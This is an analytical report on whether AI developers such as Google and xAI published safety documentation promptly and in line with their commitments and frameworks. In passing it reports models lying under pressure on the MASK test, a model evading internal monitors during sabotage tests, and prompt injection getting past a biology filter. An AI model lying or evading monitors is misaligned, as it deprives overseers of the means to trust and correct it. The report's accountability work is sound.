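But Doshi had defended experimental releases as limited ones, and Google soon rolled this one out to free users. Its announcement said it wanted to get its "most intelligent model into more people's hands asap". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared this to a carmaker that sells a vehicle and asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. The comparison is unfair insofar as Google had run some tests first, but it does show that an "experimental" label doesn't protect the person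 using the product. A model that can help someone plan an attack can do so under any label, and the company alone decides when to remove the label.

The parliamentarians' argument is stronger than Google's. They use the word in its ordinary sense, and Google's definition would let a company postpone its obligations indefinitely by never declaring a model finished. The footnote in the May card further weakens Google's position, since the "experimental" and "preview" models were the same.

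Even if Google deployed the model on 25 March, that gives the letter only limited support, because paragraph I would have required Google to assess the risks by that date, not to publish the results.

### Whether Google assessed the risks in time

Google said in early April that it had, but its statement to Fortune specifically mentioned only development evaluations and assurance evaluations. In the model card, Google listed the evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, which cover severe risks, as a separate item. Google used the word "including" in the statement, so the omission alone doesn't show that it hadn't run them.

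In the April card, Google wrote that evaluations and red teaming "were held prior to release". This is not decisive, because Google wrote the card for the preview it released on 16 April, so "release" may mean that date rather than 25 March. The May version omits "prior to release" from the same sentence, perhaps only because an editor tidied it now that the card covered two versions of the model.

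Google also wrote in the May card that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 would probably stay below the framework's thresholds. Google sets an alert level well below each threshold. If a model stays under the alert level, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the threshold. On this logic, Google could release Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing that model's own severe-risk tests. The results fit the assumption, since Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded one alert level but no threshold.

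None of this establishes that Google released the model before testing it for severe risks. If it did, the question is whether a forecast based on an older model's results counts as an assessment of the new one. In paragraph I, companies commit to assessing the risks of a model "before deploying that model", which suggests that it doesn't. Google could answer that the text doesn't specify a method and that its forecast was correct. The cards give no dates for any of the tests, so an outsider has to mark paragraph I as "cannot be determined", and Bankston's first explanation remains a reasonable suspicion.

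### Whether Google explained the role of outsiders

The charge under paragraph VIII is stronger. Fortune asked Google about government testing in April and got no answer. The 28 April model card mentions "third party external testers" without naming any. Google named some of them only in August, when TIME was preparing its story on the letter. It also disclosed then that it had given UK AISI the model only after release.

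PauseAI wrote its background paper before that disclosure. The "explicit" violation it alleged, Google's refusal to say whether governments were involved, was accurate when the paper was published but partly out of date by the day the letter came out. Google could argue that paragraph VIII sets no deadline, so an explanation in August still counts. That argument is weakened by Google having left a direct question unanswered for more than four months, which is closer to refusing than to being late. If paragraph VIII requires an explanation for each model, Google was in breach from April to August. If one general statement covers every model, the charge depends on what Google had already told the public about outside testing in general.

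### Objections to the letter

When the letter came out, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices and wants them to be more open, objected that Google had not necessarily broken a commitment. The pledge quoted in the press was to "publicly report" a model's capabilities, and neither that pledge nor the earlier White House one requires the report on the day of release.

Defenders of the letter made two replies. The first was that people understand a promise to tell the public about a danger as a promise to do so in time for the warning to be useful, and a company that meant something else could easily have written "within two months of release". The second was that the objection addressed the wrong clause. This is correct, since the undated pledge featured in TIME's article, whereas the letter quotes paragraphs I, VII and VIII, and PauseAI's paper depends on I and VIII.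 One defender added that the delay mattered less in itself than as a sign that Google had broken its promise to test the model thoroughly before releasing it.

After reading this, Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter without having read everything, and agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments for Gemini 2.5, but suggested that these particular commitments might not be worth caring much about.

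Stein-Perlman also objected that public release is a poor time to demand information, because most of the risk comes from the company's internal use of a model. The letter's defenders granted that openness about internal use might be more valuable. But they said Google had made a promise about public releases, and if nobody held it to that promise, companies would learn that they could ignore such promises. On this point, Stein-Perlman was mainly asking which promises would reduce risk the most, while the letter was about whether Google had kept one it had already made.

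Stein-Perlman also thought Google was an odd target, ranking it third at worst among companies for publishing test results, far ahead of Meta and xAI. The facts reported at the time support the general point. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and Nolan found Meta's Llama 4 card about as brief as Google's first one.

Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies but had chosen Google because it was nearby. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British politicians have more influence over a company there than over one in California. The letter's defenders added that Meta and xAI already had a poor reputation for safety, while few people knew that Google had fallen short. These are sensible reasons for a campaign, but pressuring a company that publishes late while saying little about one that publishes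 nothing could still teach companies not to publish. The comparison with Meta and xAI has no bearing on whether Google kept its promise.

### What Google published with later models

Google's next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, came out in November 2025, less than three months after the letter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the publication and release dates in a single line, "Published / Model Release: November 2025". This time the card contains results for every risk area in the framework. In the same month, the company published a much longer document on severe risks, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Comparable detail on Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken over a month to appear. The new card is slightly less precise about dates, however. It gives only the month, while the April 2025 card gave an exact date, so a reader can't use it to count a delay in days.

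Gemini 3.1 Pro is the more interesting case because Google published a model card while the model was still a preview, although Doshi had said in April 2025 that a card could wait for the production launch. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page dates the release to 19 February 2026. Google's developer page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*, offers the model only in versions labelled "preview" and links to the card. TechInformed quoted a benchmark score from the card when it covered the rollout, so the card must have been public at about the time of the launch.

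The newer card was published quickly but gives less detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation under the framework, with about a paragraph of results for each risk area. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's training data, known limitations and safeguards. For details of the severe-risk evaluations, it refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which the company wrote three months earlier about a less capable model. On a set of AI research tasks, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 times the score of a human-written solution, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, and readers can't learn from the older report how the newer model reached its score. Google DeepMind's page on frontier safety lists a framework version from April 2026, but the only full safety report it shows is still the one for Gemini 3 Pro.

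Google has changed its practice but has made no new promise to meet the letter's demands. On the first demand, Google wrote in the Gemini 3 Pro report that it assesses risks for "the first external deployment of a new frontier AI model". An experimental public release seems to qualify, but Google did not say so. On the second, it has published sooner without committing to a timetable. If anything, it has promised less, because the card of 16 April 2025 promised reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences" and that sentence was gone by 9 May. On the third, the Gemini 3 Pro report describes what outsiders tested and found in several risk areas, but in those passages it calls them only "third party evaluator(s)" and gives no names or dates. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro does not mention outside testers.

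The improvement can't safely be credited to the letter, because Google may have been preparing for new rules anyway. The EU's code of practice appeared in July 2025, and California's legislators passed SB 53 that September, both before Gemini 3 Pro came out. By the time Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, SB 53 was in force and required a report no later than deployment. The letter probably did get Google to give TIME the names of the outside testers.

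Two launches are also a short record. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reported on 3 September 2026 that Google was releasing its smallest models at a record pace but had not yet released its next flagship. That launch would show whether the new practice had lasted.

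## Comparing release dates with publication dates across companies

Google took 22 days to publish a safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a figure that is hard to judge without knowing how long other companies take. For a comparable figure, a checker counts the days from the public's first access to another model until its developer's first safety document. The checker must decide what counts as public access and what counts as a safety document, and for some models these decisions change the result by weeks.

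### When the count starts and stops

Grok 4.20, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, has at least three possible release dates. xAI opened a public beta on 17 February 2026. Puter's *xAI*, a catalogue page for programmers, lists the beta under 12 March, and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* gives 14 April as the date of general availability on Google's service. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April. Depending on which release date is used, xAI published the card 49 days after release, 26 days after, or 7 days before.

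February is the best starting point, because the measure is meant to show how long people used a model without a published account of its risks. xAI wrote in the card that the model was already available in its consumer apps.

Release dates also differ between countries. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that companies have sometimes launched models late in Europe or not at all. A checker in London might therefore record a release date weeks later than a checker in San Francisco, unless both use the earliest date in any country. Paid access should count as a release if anyone can buy it. OpenAI first offered Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, only on its $200-a-month plan, but any member of the public could subscribe.

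The end date depends on what counts as a safety document. After xAI released Grok 4 without a card in July 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, posted that xAI had run "dangerous capability evals". Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that Hendrycks gave no results. Users learn almost nothing about the model from a post like that. A reasonable minimum is a document from the developer, about that model, with at least one safety result. Even a thin card would meet this standard. If only documents with results on dangerous capabilities counted, Google's gap would grow from 22 days to 34.

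### Archives and silent edits

The date on a card is the developer's own claim. Web archives such as the Wayback Machine provide a check because they save timestamped copies of web pages. The developer published the card between the last copy without it and the first copy with it.

News reports and blogs can serve the same purpose. Willison (2025), a software developer who reviews new models, wrote the day after Grok 4's launch that it had no model card, and Nolan found none a week later. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025", so there may have been an earlier version. But AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes it as xAI's first model card and says xAI published it with its safety framework, about a week before releasing a coding model at the end of August. The card was therefore probably first published on August 20.

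Saved copies also show changes that a developer hasn't announced. OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* on 25 February 2025. On the announcement page, the company rated the tool "medium" in four risk categories, including persuasion and model autonomy. A copy on OpenAI's newer safety website has the same February date but contains a table with three categories, including AI self-improvement. OpenAI did not adopt those categories until that April, and it described the card for its o3 model as the first under the new version of its framework.

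The table can't have been in the February card. It also contradicts the text further down the page, which still lists the four old categories, so a mistake in moving the card to a new website seems more likely than an attempt to mislead. But someone who relied on this copy could conclude that OpenAI had assessed Deep Research against thresholds that did not yet exist.

xAI, which took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, made larger changes to SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The original included results on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Grok 4.5 scored 80.4%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 0.0% because, according to a footnote, it had refused the task. In the revised card, SpaceXAI replaced the zero with 78.1%, having switched to the figures that rival developers had published themselves. Grok's lead over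 Opus fell from 80 percentage points to about two.

The revision also seems to have introduced an error. On DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, Grok 4.5 originally scored 85.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 84.8%. The revised figures are 38.4% and 40.7%, which are the two models' scores on an unrelated test on the previous page, so somebody probably pasted in the wrong chart. The cover gives the revision date, but the card doesn't open with a list of changes, so a reader would have to compare the two versions to notice the changes.

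xAI handled its next card better. The revised SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) opens with a changelog, which mentions corrected results on hacking, self-harm and honesty tests. It doesn't give the old figures, so anyone who wants to know how large the corrections were still needs the earlier copy. OpenAI (2026) similarly marked its GPT-5.5 card as updated on 24 April 2026 and explained that it had added information about safeguards.

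Most edits matter much less than these. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline*, a log kept by an outside monitoring service, records a July 2026 change to the GPT-5.5 card that affected only the list of related links at the bottom. ConductAtlas also recorded OpenAI removing links to several system cards from a safety page and adding a "Load more" button, which made the cards slightly harder to find but didn't change their contents.

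### Ten launches

The table below uses the earliest public access anywhere and the first document that meets the minimum standard above.

| Model | First public access | First safety document | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 |
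| Meta Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Short card, released with the model | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No system card | No end date |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| xAI Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 49 |
| xAI Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 |
| xAI Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |

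Independent pages support most of xAI's launch dates. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 on its cloud service, lists 9 July 2025 as the release date. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July 2026. Forkast, however, described that day's release as early access for users of the Cursor coding tool and dated the public launch to 9 July. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) confirms the August date. The table has no 2026 launches by Anthropic, Meta or Chinese signatories such as Zhipu, so it does not show how promptly those companies published that year.

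The delay for Deep Research followed OpenAI's staged release. The tool ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released separately. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted the lack of a system card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming". *We’re in Deep Research*, the essay that quotes him, called the launch "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments.

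Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, recorded that OpenAI published the card on the day it opened the tool to its $20-a-month subscribers. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had completed safety tests and governance reviews before the first launch, on 2 February, and had run further tests in the weeks between the two releases. If so, it could have published at least an outline of its results at the first launch.

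Grok 4 is a more serious case. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, and it did not respond when Nolan asked whether a card existed or would be published. When the card appeared, it contained information that users and governments would have wanted in July. xAI named the model's "expert-level biology capabilities" as the area of highest concern. The consumer version of Grok 4 scored 71% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, against 22.1% for human experts.

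xAI also reported that it had installed filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. But the card covers the versions "now available to our customers", and xAI had changed the model's instructions after launch because of embarrassing answers. A reader can't tell which of the safeguards were working on 9 July. Microsoft ran its own safety evaluations and found Grok 4 "less aligned" than other models it offered directly, but most users had no means of doing the same.

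### The defences, and the promises they answer

Developers have defended late or missing cards by saying that the model was not at the frontier, was only a preview, belonged to a family they had already documented, or would get a report later.

According to Nolan, OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model because o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. OpenAI released those two models two days after GPT-4.1, so the comparison was slightly premature, but the general point is probably right. The argument fits the White House pledge that OpenAI signed better than it fits the Seoul definition, which counts a model as frontier even if it only matches the most advanced models.

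OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* advertised that the new models beat GPT-4o and its smaller version "across the board". GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on a standard test of fixing real software bugs, 21.4 percentage points more than GPT-4o. Willison (2025) reports in *GPT-4.1* that it also beat GPT-4.5 on coding tests. Still, the result is odd, because OpenAI had published system cards for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so programmers who switched to the better model moved from one with a system card to one without. This doesn't break the pledge, but it is a large gap in what the pledge covers.

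xAI argued more openly in a similar situation. In the card for its coding model Grok Code Fast 1, quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company reasoned that the model posed a low risk partly because its dangerous capabilities were weaker than Grok 4's. Whether or not the argument is sound, xAI made it in a published card, where readers could compare it with the test results.

Google's defence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a preview is the weakest. The White House pledge applies to "all new significant model public releases", and a preview open to anyone is a public release. Developers can also document unfinished models. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 a "research preview" and still gave it a full system card. More than a year later, it published a card for the GPT-5.6 preview and promised an updated one at general availability, which it then issued. After Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google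 itself published a card for Gemini 3.1 Pro while that model was still a preview.

The family defence is reasonable if the developer publishes something new about each model. OpenAI documented GPT-5.1 in an addendum to the GPT-5 card, with new results, including tests covering users in a mental health crisis and emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. The White House wording allows this, because it covers only "significant" releases and doesn't specify a separate document for each one.

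Google's promise to publish one full report per model family is harder to defend, because when a developer waits for the whole family, the first users go uninformed the longest.

Neither the White House nor the Seoul reporting pledge sets a deadline, so a company that promises to publish a report later is hard to fault under their wording. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Google promised its next technical report once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. Google kept that promise in late June, about three months after the public got the model. But Google also decided when the series became generally available, so it had in effect promised to publish on a date of its own choosing.

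### Whether the delays shrank

Publication delays were shorter in the second half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Three of the six launches in the table from 2025 had delays of about three to six weeks, and GPT-4.1 never got a card. The last three launches had delays of six, zero and zero days. Google also improved, publishing cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about the time of launch.

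The improvement is probably smaller than it looks from these figures. Most of the 2025 launches are in the table because people complained about them, while the 2026 launches are there because they were major releases. OpenAI was not usually late in 2025, as GPT-4.5 shows, and the longest delay in the table, for Grok 4.20, was in 2026. The clearest change is at xAI, whose delay fell from 49 days to six to none within six months.

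Several things could explain the change:

- **Public criticism.** This fits some of the timing at xAI. Forkast criticised the company for launching Grok 4.5 without a card, which then appeared within a week, and the next model had one on launch day. But xAI had faced louder criticism over Grok 4 in July 2025 and still took seven weeks to document Grok 4.20.
- **California's SB 53.** The law has required a report no later than deployment since January 2026, so it offers a good reason for same-day cards. It can't be the whole explanation, because two of xAI's launches that year had no card at first. That doesn't prove that xAI broke the law, since a company could argue that a beta is not a deployment or publish the required report in another form.
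- **The EU code of practice.** EU duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and xAI published the Grok 4 card 18 days later, with a reference to customers in the EU. The code mainly requires reports to EU officials, with public summaries in some cases. A company that has to finish a report for officials before launch can publish a version of it at little extra cost.
- **Competition.** Companies in a hurry may launch before the paperwork is ready, and xAI released Grok 4.6 only a month after Grok 4.5. But a card can also help to sell a model.

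xAI's cards support that last point. The Grok 4 card is about seven pages of safety results with almost no advertising. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI gives its primary purpose as describing the model's capabilities "to indicate where this model is most useful". About 21 pages cover coding, office work, engineering, research and search, mostly with charts that compare Grok with its rivals. About 11 pages cover safety. A company has every commercial reason to publish a document like that on launch day.

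The evidence doesn't separate these causes. Regulation looks like the strongest common factor, since companies in both California and Europe knew by autumn 2025 what the rules would require, and Google's practice improved around then. xAI's uneven record suggests that a legal duty alone was not enough to make companies publish promptly, at least in its first months.

### Prompt cards and thorough tests

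A model card published on release day can still be poor. AI safety researchers criticized Llama 4's brief card, as Nolan reported. The Future of Life Institute's review describes a 22-page technical report from another developer that had no content on safety evaluations. A card published promptly can also contain errors, as xAI's corrections to the Grok 4.6 results show.

GPT-6 Astra is a better example of what prompt publication can achieve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the full system card on launch day, disclosed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It also reported that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Users and officials therefore had this information when it was most useful to them.

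A card's publication date doesn't reliably show how carefully the model was tested. OpenAI said it tested Deep Research carefully, although the card was late, and a card published on time may follow rushed testing. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that outside testers reported. METR had seven days with an earlier version of GPT-4.5, whose card was published on launch day, and about three weeks with GPT-5.

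## Comparing a model's documentation with its developer's safety framework

A model card published promptly can still omit tests that the developer promised to run. A checker finds such gaps by comparing the card with the developer's safety framework. Frameworks can be easier to check against than the Seoul commitments, because each company writes its own and can name particular risks, tests and safeguards.

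### The procedure

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Find the version of the framework in force on the day the public first got the model.
2. List each risk in that version, with the test for it, the threshold, and the safeguard the developer must add if the model crosses the threshold.
3. Look for each item in the card and in any document the card links to.
4. Give each item one of these findings:
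   - **Reported:** a reader can compare the result with the threshold.
   - **Reported without enough detail to judge:** the card mentions the test or gives a score, but a reader lacks the threshold or the conditions of the test.
   - **Absent:** neither the card nor any linked document covers the item.
   - **Changed by a late amendment:** the developer altered the requirement shortly before the launch, so the card may match the new version but not the old one.

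The wording of a finding matters. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention the company's Frontier Safety Framework. The card dated 16 April does name the framework but gives no results, so the tests count as reported without enough detail, and the results as absent. Google could easily rebut a critic who said it had ignored its framework altogether.

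The second step is often the hardest. If a framework describes a threshold only in words, the developer decides what score would reach it. Unusually, xAI published two numerical limits. A framework can also be unclear about which safeguards the developer must apply once a model crosses a threshold, an ambiguity central to the 2026 allegations that OpenAI broke California's law.

### xAI's ceiling on lying

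MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, measures how often a model lies under pressure. xAI used a set of 1,000 questions. A tester puts the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie and records its answer. In a separate conversation, the tester asks about the same matter neutrally to find out what the model treats as true. The answer under pressure counts as a lie if the model's neutral answers are consistent and it contradicts them, so a model with no settled view on a question can't count as lying about it. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies.

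In the framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August, the company made it a condition of deployment that a system's dishonesty rate on MASK stay below one in two. xAI (2025) kept that ceiling when it revised the framework in December. The rates in its cards are as follows:

| Model and mode | Date of card | Framework at launch | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, programmers' version | 20 August 2025 | February 2025 draft | 43% | Yes, but the ceiling came later |
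| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | August 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | August 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | August 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | August 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | December 2025 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes, if the modified test counts |
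| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | 7 April 2026 | December 2025 | Not reported | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | June 2026 | 0.67%, with new grading | No ceiling in force |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | June 2026 | 1.90%, with new grading | No ceiling in force |

xAI launched four of these models while the ceiling was in force, and two of them exceeded it in at least one mode.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, before it set the 50% ceiling on MASK scores. Its only framework at the time was a February draft, which xAI (2025) expected to apply to "future models not currently in development". The company planned to update the draft within three months but took about six. The new framework and the Grok 4 model card have the same date, so xAI almost certainly knew that Grok 4 had scored 43% when it published the ceiling. Grok 4's pass therefore shows little. xAI also gave no MASK result for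 the version of Grok 4 in its consumer apps.

Grok Code Fast 1 is the clearest failure. In the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, xAI reported a rate of 71.9% and acknowledged that this was worse than Grok 4's. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer any query that did not show clear intent to do something prohibited. xAI was not seriously concerned, because it had built the model for coding and did not expect it to be widely used as a general assistant. But earlier in the card, it had given the model's possible use for general chat as a reason to run most of Grok 4's tests on it.

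Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the ceiling applied to deployment "full stop", whatever the model's use or abilities. He is right about the sentence that sets the ceiling, but xAI acknowledged elsewhere in the framework that the benefits of a release might sometimes outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified. That clause might have covered a coding model, but xAI did not invoke it in the card. On the documents alone, xAI deployed a model that did not meet the framework's condition and gave a reason that the condition did not allow for.

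Grok 4 Fast can answer with or without reasoning first, and it passed only with reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also reports that the rates fell to 21% with reasoning and 54% without when testers added an instruction to be truthful. The model therefore still failed without reasoning.

In its framework, xAI listed an instruction to avoid deception among its safeguards, but the Grok 4 Fast model card is inconsistent about whether customers got that instruction. In one passage xAI wrote that it had implemented the measure, and in another that the deployed instructions did not tell the model to avoid deception. If the second passage is correct, the product lacked a safeguard listed in the framework, and a reader could learn this only by comparing the two documents.

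Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point in its reasoning mode. If the 1,000 questions are treated as a random sample, its rate of 49% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the true rate could be above or below the ceiling. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) concludes that honesty training "drops the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies", but it also shows that both modes lied more often than Grok 4. xAI may have meant that the rate would have been higher without the training, but it didn't publish the figure that would show this.

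For Grok 4.20, xAI used a "modified version" of MASK without explaining the modification. It suggested that the fall to 27% was partly due to the model's improved ability to follow instructions. It did not test the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because MASK replaces the instructions those copies need. This is a reasonable technical explanation, but the framework did not exempt such systems, and xAI released the mode without showing that it met the condition.

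The drop to 0.67% for Grok 4.5 is even harder to interpret. By then the company had switched to "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This may well be fairer, since saying something false in a role isn't lying. But SpaceXAI did not publish a score under the old grading, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a more honest model and how much from a more lenient test. The company also called the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Grok 4.6's rate was nearly three times as high, though still under 2%.

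### What a numerical ceiling leaves out

Because the ceiling was numerical, anyone with the two documents could find that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded it, without expertise in AI or access to the model. A verbal threshold would have been considerably less useful, because xAI could have called the same score acceptable and left critics to argue about what "acceptable" meant.

But the framework gave the number without specifying which mode or instructions to test, how to grade role play, or how to handle the margin of error. Each of these affected at least one verdict in the table. The framework also didn't specify what should happen if a model failed, so a reader can't tell whether xAI should have withdrawn the model, retrained it or restricted its use.

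Passing the test may also be weak evidence of safety. Under a limit of one in two, a model that lies on 49% of the questions passes. Stein-Perlman argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that a capable model pursues goals of its own against its developer's wishes. xAI had chosen the test to measure traits that could make losing control of a model more likely. The link is plausible but loose, since repeating a false marketing claim on request is very different from hiding a plan. A week after first publishing the criticism, Stein-Perlman wrote that xAI had not replied.

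xAI's other ceiling was more closely tied to a severe risk. The company promised that its systems would answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set it had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Stein-Perlman noted that xAI did not say in August whether it had met this condition.

The relevant figures in the Grok 4.1 card are for the filter that screens questions before the model sees them. xAI reported that the filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the restricted chemistry questions. Since the model can refuse some of what gets through, the system would have answered at most 3% of such questions, which is within the limit. When testers disguised the questions with prompt injection (text designed to trick the system), the filter missed 20% in biology and 12% in chemistry. The framework does not specify whether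 the limit applies to disguised questions, and the card doesn't show how many of them the model went on to answer. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI replaced these figures with a statement that the filter refused "almost all direct requests". The limit was still in force, but by April readers could no longer make even the partial check that was possible in November.

A developer may also stop reporting a test that its framework names. In its December 2025 framework, xAI listed BioLP-bench, which asks a model to find mistakes in laboratory instructions, among the benchmarks it used. Grok 4 had scored 47% and Grok 4.1 37%, compared with 38% for human experts. The Grok 4.20 card gives no BioLP-bench result and doesn't explain why. The procedure is good at finding gaps like this, though this one is small because xAI had reserved the right to change its list and did report other biology tests.

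The procedure can't detect an error that is consistent across the documents. xAI described its test of whether models refuse harmful requests as covering six languages. Outsiders could not have learned from the documents that a mistake in the settings had limited earlier results to English until xAI disclosed it in the Grok 4.1 card. With all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of the harmful requests, while the cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast had reported rates of zero.

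### Amendments shortly before a launch

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June no longer mentions MASK and contains no numerical ceiling. xAI now decides whether a risk is acceptable by reviewing unpublished "risk tiers" and weighing all the evidence together. Axios reported the launch of Grok 4.5 eight days after the framework took effect. Anyone who checked that model only against the framework in force would find no limit on lying.

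xAI may have had a more innocent reason for changing its framework than the timing suggests. The new framework borrows much of its structure and vocabulary from the EU code of practice, and xAI was one of several companies that updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Grok 4.5 would also have stayed well below the old ceiling, at least under the new grading. The framework is stricter in some respects, since xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and requires evaluations before public release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found a wider pattern, in which the fuller frameworks published by leading companies sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

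The new framework doesn't fit the later cards well. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI wrote that the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry was below the safety thresholds, and cited the June framework as the document that defines them. But the framework gives no figures for those thresholds to compare with the model's scores.

The June framework has four main risk areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 include no manipulation test. xAI had included one in the Grok 4.20 card, when its framework did not yet list manipulation as a separate area.

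Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 for models above certain thresholds, including security against theft of the model's weights. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement to exclude theft by "sophisticated insiders", broadly employees who had, or could request, access to systems that handle the weights. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that a company shouldn't weaken a requirement at the last minute to meet it.

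Anthropic could fairly reply that trusted insiders are among the hardest thieves to stop, and that it had applied Level 3 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it. Even so, a checker should compare a card with the previous version of a framework as well as the current one. A checker who read only the current version would see the narrower requirement Anthropic had to meet, but not that the company had recently promised more.

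Anthropic has since revised the policy. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute called Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed and praised its commitments to third-party audits, but urged the company to reverse changes it made in version 3.0.

Developers need to amend their frameworks as tests become outdated, but they should explain the changes. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. xAI's June framework includes general remarks about learning from experience, but it doesn't list the changes or explain why the two ceilings were dropped.

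### When the results don't support the conclusion

A model card can report results for every test in the framework and still not justify the developer's decision. Stein-Perlman made this argument about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). The companies published test results and concluded that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. But many of the scores looked high, particularly in biology and hacking, and the companies usually didn't explain why such scores were compatible with safety. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies failed to draw out their models' full abilities in testing, and published too little for outsiders to tell how much the results understated those abilities.

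xAI's later cards have the same weakness. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI reasoned that the model did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities" and therefore did not substantially increase the risk. This compares the model with its rivals and not with any level of danger. If every developer reasoned this way, all their models could become dangerous together without any one of them reporting a problem.

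SpaceXAI described Grok 4.5's biology knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" and concluded that the model would give limited help to someone already trained. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting test on which human experts scored about 22%.

The conclusion that the model provides limited help may be correct. xAI had warned in earlier cards that these human scores probably understate what specialists can do on familiar topics, and answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. SpaceXAI also reported that Grok 4.5, with its safeguards on, correctly refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries, but that figure measures the safeguards rather than the model's knowledge. To assess the conclusion, a reader would need to know what score the company would have found concerning and why it was not concerned by a score three times the human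 one.

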